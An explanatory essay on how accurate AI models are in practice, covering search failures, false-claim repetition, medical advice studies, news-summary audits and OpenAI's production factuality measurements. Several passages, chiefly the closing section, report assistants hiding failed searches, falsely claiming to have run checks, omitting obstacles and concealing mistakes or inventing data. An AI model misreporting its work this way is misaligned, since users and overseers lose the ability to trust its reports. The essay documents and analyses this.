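SimpleQA may overstate how accurate models are when they can search, because its questions have short answers that the test-makers had already found on the web. Google's FACTS Leaderboard covers a wider range of tasks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025) reports that even the best models were wrong about one time in three, averaged over four tests. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at the time, did best on questions it could research, scoring 83.8%, but still got about one question in six wrong. It scored 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory,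 69.0% on using a supplied document and 46.1% on questions about images.

Search can fail at several points. The assistant may not search because its confidence in an answer is already high. When the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested assistants in May and June 2025, ChatGPT was among those that still named Francis as pope. An assistant can also find a good page and misinterpret it. The Decoder describes how Microsoft's chatbot processed court reports and accused the journalist who had written them of the crimes.

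Or the page itself may be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asks ten leading chatbots about false claims circulating online. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported these results:

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

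In between, most of the chatbots gained web search. They corrected false claims more often, but they also repeated them almost twice as often, because they no longer declined to answer. Accuracy and false answers rose together, as they do in reasoning models that attempt more questions. NewsGuard chose false claims that were spreading, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary questions.

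The problem continued in August 2026, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images concerning wars and the royal family. Some models repeated the falsehoods both before and after Full Fact published its corrections, so having an accurate page on the web wasn't enough to stop the errors. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes dozens of major errors in this trial. It also quotes Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, so many people now see AI answers without opening a chatbot.

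An assistant can also hide a failed search from the user. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that needs search while the search tool is unavailable, then checking whether its final message mentions the problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used maximum reasoning. This improvement in truthfulness didn't require the model to have more knowledge of the world.

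### People using medical advice

An accurate model can still leave its users with the wrong answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

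The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than the control group, most of whom used ordinary web searches.

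In the conversations, many users left out important symptoms, perhaps because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

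Improving the model's knowledge can't help much if most failures come from the conversation. Suppose users give enough information 80% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users recognize it as the right one 60% of the time. The whole process then succeeds 46% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6). Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase this to only 48%, while raising users' recognition rate to 80% would increase it to 61%.

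Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with patients played by a language model. Neither these simulations nor medical exam questions predicted how badly people would do. A developer could therefore improve a model's scores on both without helping patients.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. They do give better answers in tests. On HealthBench Professional, which scores replies to clinicians against lists of criteria, OpenAI reported 51.8 points for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers were slightly shorter than Sol's, so its lead didn't come from writing more. But the test doesn't measure what a patient does next.

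Chatbots also still make serious mistakes when answering the public. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they miss signs of an error or because they trust the system's judgement above their own. The report also noted that models had become better at recalling facts, but that even the leading ones still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates.

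### News and public claims

Journalists have checked assistants' answers about the news on a larger scale. In a BBC study published in February 2025, about half of the answers about the BBC's own reporting had significant problems, as Tech.co's *Study* reports. The EBU and the BBC then organized a wider test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists working in 14 languages assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

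They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes poor sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact, although some commentary, such as Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), treated it as the share of answers that were wrong. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, which is closer to a rate of false answers.

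Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice as often as the other assistants, mainly because of poor sourcing. All four assistants could search the web, so these differences probably depend at least as much on how each company finds and cites pages as on what its model learned in pretraining.

Among answers that BBC journalists assessed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in the later one. Such figures are hard to interpret because, as The Decoder points out, the first study had no independent reviewers and didn't measure how often people make similar mistakes when they summarize the news.

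Mistakes about news can also reduce trust in the outlets that an assistant cites. The blog Status-Q (2025) quotes BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. In the same research, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

Full Fact began a more regular check in 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The first report, published in October, is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* after answers that changed from day to day.

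The results were better than the title suggests. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, although in one of them a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations.

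A chatbot's answer can change overnight for reasons unrelated to its training data. The model may generate its words partly at random, the search tool may return different pages, or the company may have updated the product. A test run only once can miss all of these effects. Full Fact's test had only 22 questions, though, which is too few to show how often chatbots are wrong in general.

### Measurements from ChatGPT traffic

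AI companies can measure errors on the questions people actually ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for GPT-5, shows results on prompts from real use, with web search available. Another language model extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them.

| Model | Incorrect claims, as a share of all claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
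|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave answers with a major error 78% less often than o3 did. It made almost as many correct claims per answer, so the improvement didn't come just from saying less. This is some of the best evidence that a newer model can be much more truthful in ordinary use. The result doesn't show that more training text was the cause, since OpenAI also changed how it trained its models to reason and use search.

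Later figures are hard to compare with these. Aigazine, a technology site, gives results from the system card for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Major errors appeared in 5.8% of that model's answers, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 therefore did better than GPT-5 on the later test, though its rate was higher than the 4.8% reported for GPT-5 in the earlier document. Between the two documents, GPT-5's rate of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, while its share of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. The prompts, the grading or the model itself must have changed between the two tests.

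The comparison within the later test is more reliable and shows progress wasn't steady. GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement only reversed that increase.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. By the company's own measurement, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*). That could be a fall from 10% of answers to 3.2% or from 1% to 0.32%, which would mean very different things to a user.

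OpenAI changed the hallucination rates it published for GPT-6 Astra within hours of announcing the model in September. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, the company first published rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and later restored the original figures. OpenAI said that such results vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run. Astra's rate was clearly lower than Sol's each time, but the first change halved it, so the absolute level is much less certain than the ranking. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

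The system card's section on hallucinations uses a different kind of test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI says Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use, because these cases are unusually prone to hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, again tests hallucination on cases that users had flagged.

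A test built from past mistakes can favour a new model. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong. Each model always misses the same questions, but its mistakes are unrelated to the other's. On a test made up of the first model's mistakes, the first model would get every question wrong and the second only 5%. If many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, some of Astra's advantage could come from this effect. User reports also leave out the most convincing errors, because users don't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

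Company data is still valuable because no outside test has such a realistic mix of questions. It can show whether one model makes fewer errors than another on the same prompts with the same grading. It is much weaker evidence of how often a user will receive a false answer, because the grader is a model that can make mistakes and can't check claims about a user's private affairs. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that its grader agreed with human checkers on whether claims were correct only 75% of the time.

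### Reports on a model's own work

Assistants now carry out long tasks as well as answering questions, so users also depend on assistants' reports about their own work. Newer models don't always do better here either. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in a test of programming tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonest reports, such as false claims to have run a check. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often.

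OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI listed the increase among the main safety findings in the models' system card. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduce these omissions.

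Similar problems also seem to occur outside the tests. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Early testers of GPT-6.2 also complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of them had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026).

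More pretraining text is unlikely to prevent such omissions, because a model that gets an error message when it tries to open a file already has the information its user needs.
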